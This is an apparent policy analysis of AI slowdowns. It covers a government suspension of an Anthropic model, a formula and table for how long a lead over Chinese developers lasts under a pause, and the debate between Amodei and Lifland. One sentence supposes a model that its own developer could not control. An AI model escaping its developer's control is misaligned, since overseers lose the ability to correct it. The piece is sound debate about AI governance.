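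The government's halt failed as a form of coordination because only Anthropic had to stop. Its competitors could keep selling their models and training new ones, just as if Anthropic had chosen to wait. A government that halts one company's model can therefore help that company's rivals, even when it has good reason to act. Developers might also become less willing to report faults if they thought a report could lead to a shutdown that did not apply to their competitors.

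The lasting damage to Anthropic seems to have been small. Its revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, and the suspension was one of several possible reasons growth slowed.

In this case the government could already act quickly, which weakens the argument that it needs new powers to stop a model in an emergency but strengthens the argument for a better procedure. In his June essay Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under his proposal, officials would need an independent assessment before acting, and the same tests would apply to Anthropic's competitors.

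### Firms outside the agreement

No American law can stop a Chinese company from training a model in China and publishing its weights. A coordinated delay therefore works only until companies outside the agreement catch up.

Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind. GLM-5.3 took about eight months to nearly match Mythos at hacking, which falls within that range but covers only one skill.

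Suppose the leaders are L months ahead. Outsiders keep moving at their usual speed, and the leaders slow to a fraction s of theirs. The lead then lasts

T = L ÷ (1 − s)

months. If the leaders stop completely, s is 0 and they lose one month of lead for every month they wait. At half speed, the lead lasts twice as long.

| Lead at the start | Full stop until outsiders catch up | Half speed until outsiders catch up | Full stop that preserves a 3-month lead |
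|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 9 months |

These figures could be too low, because outsiders learn from the leaders' published research and by distilling their models, and so might slow down if the leaders released nothing new. The figures could also be too high, because customers, investors and engineers might move to companies that were still advancing.

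The table describes a halt to development. If American companies only postponed releases and kept improving their models internally, they would not lose their research lead. But the delay would protect the public from a dangerous capability only until an outsider released a model that had it. An open-weight model would matter most, because anyone could remove its safeguards. After that, keeping similar American models off the market would do little to stop criminals, though delaying a model that its own developer could not control might still be right.

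Lifland's main objection to Amodei's plan is that the American lead is much too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even the 60-to-90-day waiting period, if it delayed full automation of AI research by two months, would use up between a sixth and a third of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. If Chinese developers could be held to half their usual speed, an eight-month lead would last through a full stop of sixteen months instead of eight, though that is still far short of many years.

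If Lifland is right about the time needed, only an agreement that includes China would be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Based on the GLM-5.3 estimate, negotiators would have about eight months before the pause erased that lead, or five if the United States wanted to keep a three-month lead.
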